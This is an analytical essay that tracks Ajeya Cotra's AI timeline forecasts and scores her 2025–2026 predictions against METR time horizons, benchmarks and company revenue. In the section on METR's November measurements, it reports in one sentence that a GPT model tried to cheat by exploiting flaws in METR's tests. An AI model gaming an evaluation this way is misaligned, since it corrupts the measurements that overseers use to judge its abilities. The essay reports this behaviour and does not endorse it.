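They also disagreed about how far AI was from producing such an engineer. Kokotajlo doubted that it would take ten years and 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4. Cotra thought the 10,000-fold increase sounded about right. An increase of that size over ten years means computation grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At the pace that Astral Codex Ten reports, the same increase takes a little over seven years if only physical computation counts, and less than four if better algorithms count too. Cotra could therefore have been right about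 the computation and still have expected the engineer several years too late.

Another of their disagreements is still unresolved. In 2023, AI companies could increase training computation quickly by buying chips that were already available, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that happened, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive after. In spring 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* still predicted that growth in computation would start slowing within about three years, and mentioned early signs of a memory chip shortage.

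### Erdil's doubts about the whole approach

Erdil's date was much later because he doubted the kind of model that Cotra and Kokotajlo both used. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have agreed with Cotra's date. If the model was missing something important, he saw no other clear route to such AI and expected it to take much longer.

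A rough calculation shows how this leads to a median 40 years away. Suppose computation-based models give an 85% chance by 2063, and Erdil gives them half the weight. His overall probability by then is 50% only if he thinks the chance is about 15% if the models are wrong.

Cotra replied that the approach deserved more than half the weight because it covers so many possibilities, from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution. Erdil thought people could easily be missing something even if each omission they could name was unlikely. For example, he had accepted the evolution anchor in her report as a solid upper bound before he noticed that intelligent observers always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. He later concluded that correcting for this selection effect made little difference.

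Erdil has since moved much closer to the others. In a 2026 debate, his median for full automation was 2040, 23 years earlier than his 2023 median for remote jobs alone. His caution in 2023 may still have been reasonable, since he had always said his date depended on whether scaling would keep working.

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project, where he now works, reported in early 2026 that his median for AI able to automate coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human research teams before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues said this would probably happen in 2027. Kokotajlo's original forecast for remote jobs was also 2027, but that is a broader milestone, and the year has not yet begun.

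### A forum comment from January 2025

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt posted a forecast of when AI would help a company's AI researchers as much as if they all worked ten times as fast. The test was whether credible people inside the companies said so. He gave a 25% chance by January 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Cotra replied that her dates were now roughly similar, perhaps a year later for the 25% date and one or two years later for the 50% date. That puts her 25% date at the start of 2028 and her median at the start of 2031 or 2032.

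Cotra wrote in a comment on the 2023 dialogue that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. The progress also seemed real to her because programmers were finding the systems useful. She was still waiting for assistants that could reliably book flights and do simple shopping. She told Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2027, that her dates would have matched his if those assistants had arrived when she expected.

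Cotra had also started to defer heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thought they understood the arguments as well as she did and had far more experience with the latest AI agents, while she still didn't regularly use AI in her own work. Her agreement with Greenblatt is weak evidence that his dates are right, because she partly took them from him.

One reader compared her new dates with her 2020 model, which gave about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, and concluded that her probabilities had risen about fivefold. This probably overstates the change, because a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity is a much weaker milestone than transformative AI. Greenblatt expected AI that could automate virtually all remote work about a year and a half after that increase. If Cotra expected a similar gap, her median for automating remote work had moved from late 2036 to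 roughly 2032 or 2033.

### New milestones in 2025 and 2026

In an interview with Rob Wiblin on 20 October 2025, Cotra said she expected top-human-expert-dominating AI "probably in the early 2030s". 80,000 Hours published the interview in February 2026.

She also recalled a panel at a New York conference in 2024. The moderator asked who thought that AI would, more likely than not, be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists raised their hands, but Cotra didn't, because she expected it somewhat later. Most of the panel then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them about this, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI.

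This confusion led her to define milestones more carefully. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed asking when AI could survive and multiply indefinitely if every human disappeared. In January she considered this plausible within five to ten years.

A few weeks or months later, she divided automation into three stages in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At adequacy, AI can keep a sector going without people, even if it does so badly. At parity, the sector would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people. At supremacy, people only hinder the work, as they now do in computer chess. Agriculture has not reached the first stage, because tractors and harvesters produce nothing without people to run them.

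Cotra thought AI was close to adequacy in AI research but probably not there yet, because she expected teams of AI agents to get hopelessly stuck within weeks without human researchers. Her medians were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, the whole chain of factories, machines and power stations that AI depends on. Greenblatt's medians for similar milestones were early 2031 and late 2034, although his second milestone also required AI to be good at fighting wars.

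The gap between two medians is a poor guide to how long the second milestone will take to follow the first. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and top-human-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the second to follow within about 1.75 years if the first comes before 2035. The medians are further apart because both include a chance of very long delays, and those delays add up. Similarly, Cotra's dates in 2030 and 2032 don't mean she expects the physical economy to take two and a half years to catch up.

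### How soon could AI do without people?

In 2026, Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. She defended that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20.

Lee had spent years reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had written that small delivery robots already worked so well that they seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, partly because of repairs and low profits. He expected humanoid robots to run into the same problems, and doubted that their hands were good enough. Factories might keep using cheaper specialised machines, with people doing the last 1% of the work.

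Cotra suspected that the robots' main weakness was their AI. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make them much more useful. She also expected AI to learn physical tasks the way it had learned intellectual ones, by training on a very broad range of them. Superintelligent AI might even bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny machines based on biology.

Lee's other worry was knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra answered that companies would profit from training AI to do this work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest by experiment. Her answer is stronger for chip factories than for the many less profitable companies that supply them, where she relied on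 general-purpose robots to fill the gaps.

Her 2026 forecasts are hard to reconcile. Her median for AI reaching parity in AI production is mid-2032, but she told Lee that self-sufficient AI was ten years away. AI cannot reach parity until it can run production without people, which is close to what she means by self-sufficiency, so her median for self-sufficiency should be no later than her median for parity. The definitions may explain some of the difference, because self-sufficient AI must also keep growing, which is harder than barely sustaining itself. She may also have chosen a round number, since she added that it could well happen sooner.

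### Which dates can be compared?

Cotra's forecasts for remote work are the best evidence that she really changed her mind. She gave 2036 as her date for AI that can replace 99% of remote workers. Two years later, she gave the early 2030s for AI that beats the best expert at every remote task, which is at least as hard to build.

Her 2040 median for transformative AI and her 2032 median for AI production parity are less directly comparable. An economy in which AI matters more than people for making chips, machines and power could probably grow at 20% a year or more. If so, her median for transformative AI has moved about eight years earlier since 2022, but she has not said that the two milestones are equivalent.

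Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to her own estimate of tenfold. Greenblatt's test relied on what credible insiders say, so AI may already have passed it. If so, it passed more than a year before the date by which Cotra, in January 2025, gave it only a 25% chance of passing.

That conclusion is uncertain, because people have often overestimated how much AI helps them, and Cotra's estimate assumes that AI doubled the overall pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate a speedup of 1.7 times instead. With that figure, her calculation gives only about a four- to sixfold increase in research labour, before accounting for easy ideas running out.

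Even a tenfold increase would not be research parity. If labour and computation matter equally, taking the AI away would cut software progress to about a third of its pace. Parity would require AI working without people to sustain more than a third of the original pace, and early in 2026 Cotra expected progress without people to slow to a stop.

Cotra called METR's findings about Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that a naive extrapolation from them points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, and to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Because she presented the extrapolation as naive, it doesn't belong in the table beside her medians.

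## How have her forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out?

Nobody can yet score Cotra's dates for the 2030s, but she has made forecasts about single years. On 13 December 2024 she answered a survey about AI in 2025 run by Sage, a forecasting group. Five questions were about benchmark scores, four were about the risk categories OpenAI uses to judge how dangerous its models are, and the other two were about AI companies' revenue and how much the public cares about AI. She placed third of 413 participants.

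Cotra overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she made her forecasts, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%. Her forecasts for the risk categories were reasonably accurate, and she slightly overestimated public attention to AI.

Her worst forecast was for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December revenue multiplied by twelve). She forecast $17 billion, and Sage counted $30.5 billion. Sage had given $4.5 billion as the 2024 figure, so she expected revenue to grow nearly fourfold, and it apparently grew nearly sevenfold. A friend who looked into it thought the true 2024 figure was about $6.4 billion. From that starting point, her growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which is a fifth too low instead of nearly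 half.

In earlier years Cotra felt she had made the opposite mistake, expecting too little from AI on benchmarks and too much practical use.

### The forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts for the end of the year. The table gives her medians, her 20th to 80th percentile ranges where she stated them, and the latest figures.

| Measure | When she forecast | Her median | Her range | Latest |
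|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon | about 5 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | about a working week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | – | 174 |
| Annualised revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | on course for over $200 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | 1–7% | open |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | +4 | −10 to +8 | open |

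The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra assumed that pace would roughly continue. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The index rose 20 points in ten months, compared with the 15 she had expected in a year.

She was further off on FrontierMath. She expected AI to score about 80% on the first three tiers by the end of the year, with progress slowing as the score approached 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier.

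Revenue will probably beat her median of $110 billion too, though December's sales aren't in yet. Wiblin wrote in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. That is almost twice her median, even without xAI, but within her range. Part of the gap may come from an arithmetic error. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, which was her best guess at the growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion baseline. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

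### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how hard its tasks are by paying skilled professionals to do them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI about six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The people who do them know nothing about the project beforehand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Wiblin thinks someone who knows the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks.

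A 50% success rate is also an average, and results vary a lot between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed group.

### The correction in March

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the new model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after fixing a mistake in its analysis. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

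The interval was so wide because the tests had become almost too easy to measure AI's abilities. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured how long people took on just five of them and estimated the times for the other 26.

Cotra relied more on the individual results. The suite contained 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six runs, and solved four of them every time. AI agents had also done some very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a machine). Their work was imperfect, but better than most people had expected.

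On 5 March, seven weeks after making her forecast, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it at all.

Her original figure came from a rule of thumb. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which she rounded to twice a year. This gave 20 hours, and she raised it to 24 because growth had recently seemed faster. The general formula is

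horizon at the end of the year = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

The third column of the table gives Cotra's extrapolations from 5 hours at the start of January. She later noticed that she should have counted from 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The last two columns apply the formula starting from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, respectively.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | From 5 hours in January | From 5 hours in November | From 12 hours in February |
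|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 2024–2025 | 43 hours | 53 hours | 83 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | 68 hours | 102 hours |

Her median of 24 hours implies a doubling time of five to six months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the recent one. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. Her colleagues at METR had similar expectations. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

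Her new guess of over 100 hours matches the last figure in the table, but the starting point is very uncertain. At the same fast rate, a starting point of 5.3 hours gives 45 hours by the end of the year, and one of 66 hours gives about 560.

### What METR measured in November

In May METR warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests.

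On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models could do was doubling every 3.6 months.

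If a working week is 40 hours, the result is well above Cotra's January median and close to the top of her range, but still below her March guess of over 100 hours. Starting from 40 hours in early September, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 85 hours at the end of December, so the March guess was slightly high or about right. METR may not publish another measurement before the deadline.

METR's time horizons are less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a 40-hour horizon, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, which includes Cotra's January median and comes close to her March guess. METR also had to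 estimate most of the human times in its new tests.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. In another statistical check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

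This could have made the fast trend misleading if most of the growth had been in the easy range, but nearly all of the growth in 2025, and all of it in 2026, was above 30 minutes, in the harder range. If the horizon reached 5 hours at the end of 2025 after doubling every 3.5 months, it was about 28 minutes a year earlier.

### Do long tasks split into short ones?

Another reason Cotra expected a large increase was that she suspected a task's length is only weakly related to its difficulty beyond a few weeks of work.

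Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game, about a day's work, has separate parts, but they affect each other so much that one person will probably finish it fastest. But on a month-long project, a team can write a plan, divide the work into pieces and do them in parallel. Projects that take years nearly always need to be divided this way.

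If large projects are only collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some copies would manage the project and assign the tasks, and others would do the work and keep records for their successors.

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours but splits cleanly into 17 pieces of about 60 hours each. An AI that can reliably do 60-hour tasks can then do the whole project. Its horizon rises from 60 hours to 1,000, which is about four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate, even though it is no better at any single piece.

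If the AI succeeds at each piece half the time and nobody catches its failures, it completes all 17 about once in 130,000 attempts. At 95% per piece, it completes them about 42% of the time. A good way of checking each piece before moving on would greatly improve these odds.

Cotra thought this approach probably wouldn't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that no written plan captures. Dividing six months of work so precisely that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate.

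Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could divide up the pages and finish in a minute or two. METR already excludes tasks that are this easy to split. A team would have taken about as long as one person on the tasks METR used until early 2026, but could soon be much faster on longer ones. Further growth in METR's measure might then come mainly from AI getting better at dividing up work.

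### What AI could and couldn't do

In January Cotra also listed five tasks she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five it probably wouldn't. She was about 80% confident in each forecast, so she expected to get one wrong on each list.

| Area | Probably able to | Probably not able to |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player |
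| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Plan a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Make a film of over ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry |
| Designing games | Make a decent visual novel with two hours of play | Make a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as one she admires |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish |

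Cotra's last forecast in the right-hand column was wrong. She had thought AI probably couldn't write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. But by July, as Wiblin notes, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and by September GPT-6 Astra had helped solve other long-standing problems. These results, together with the FrontierMath score, also make her forecast about the Olympiad problem look likely to be right.

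The other tasks are harder to judge. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions demonstrations of the model playing Pokémon, but under the terms of Cotra's forecast, the model can have no special training for the game and can connect to it only through generic software. She said she would rely on friends who know the latest systems well where direct testing was too difficult. Those forecasts stay open until 31 December, and some verdicts will be matters of opinion.

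If she is right about all the rest, she will have made one error in ten forecasts, fewer than the two she expected. The lists don't show that she was overconfident, although her mathematics forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

### The 10% chance of automated AI research

Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She would count research as almost fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress by less than 25%.

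She gave lower probabilities to more extreme outcomes:

- 5% for AI that beats the best human expert in every field;
- 2.5% for self-sufficient AI;
- 0.5% for a loss of control that even the American military could not reverse.

They depended mainly on the same scenario, in which AI took over AI research mid-year and then improved very quickly.

After she published her 10% estimate, several forecasters told her it seemed a bit high, including some who generally expected advanced AI sooner than she did. By March she thought it was about right again. Automating research would still require surprisingly fast progress in creativity and in judging which ideas to pursue, and she considered it much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled it out, as a colleague had been able to in November 2025, when the longest horizon was only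 two hours.

With less than four weeks left, the forecast will almost certainly not come true. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but the estimate is uncertain (Mowshowitz gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and people were still doing much of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows how much a better AI helps a researcher, while Cotra's test is how well the AI would do without one.

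AI has improved less at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were close, however, and METR rated Opus 5.5 as borderline above its standard. A year earlier, models had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

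If AI does not automate research this year, that will be only weak evidence that 10% was too high. A forecaster who gave it a 10% chance thought there was a 90% chance it wouldn't happen, compared with 99% for a forecaster who gave it 1%, so the likelihood ratio favoring the lower forecast would be only 1.1.

### Does she usually underestimate AI?

Cotra's forecasts were too low on nearly every 2026 measure she can already check, but few of these errors are independent. The time horizon, the Epoch index and FrontierMath all depend on the general progress of the same few models, so all three rise together when that progress speeds up. Her 2025 forecasts were slightly too high on most benchmarks. Only revenue and FrontierMath look likely to exceed her forecasts in both years.

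Her mistake on time horizons resembles an older one, because both times she preferred a cautious rate to a faster one she knew about. In January 2026 she gave too much weight to a seven-year average although growth had recently sped up, and in 2020 she assumed slower algorithmic progress than her sources suggested.

Working back from a 40-hour horizon in early September, we can estimate that AI reached 24 hours in about the middle of June, in roughly half the time she had allowed. If all progress took half as long as she expected, AI that beats the best expert at any remote task would arrive around 2029 rather than the early 2030s.

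That calculation assumes that AI improves at all remote work as fast as it does at tasks a program can check. Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI is much worse at other remote work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the tasks that OpenAI's and Google's employees give to AI. He calculated how long the tasks can get before AI's success rate falls below 80%. Faisal gives his results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

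These figures can't be compared directly with Cotra's 24 hours, because an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. They may also understate what AI can do. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees hand over are impossible for anyone, whatever their length, no model can reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' real work than on METR's original tests.

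The faster this gap closes, the less it will delay AI that can do any remote job. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, but METR's staff saw a clear improvement in evaluation design within a year. METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure a trend, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects measuring one to remain difficult.
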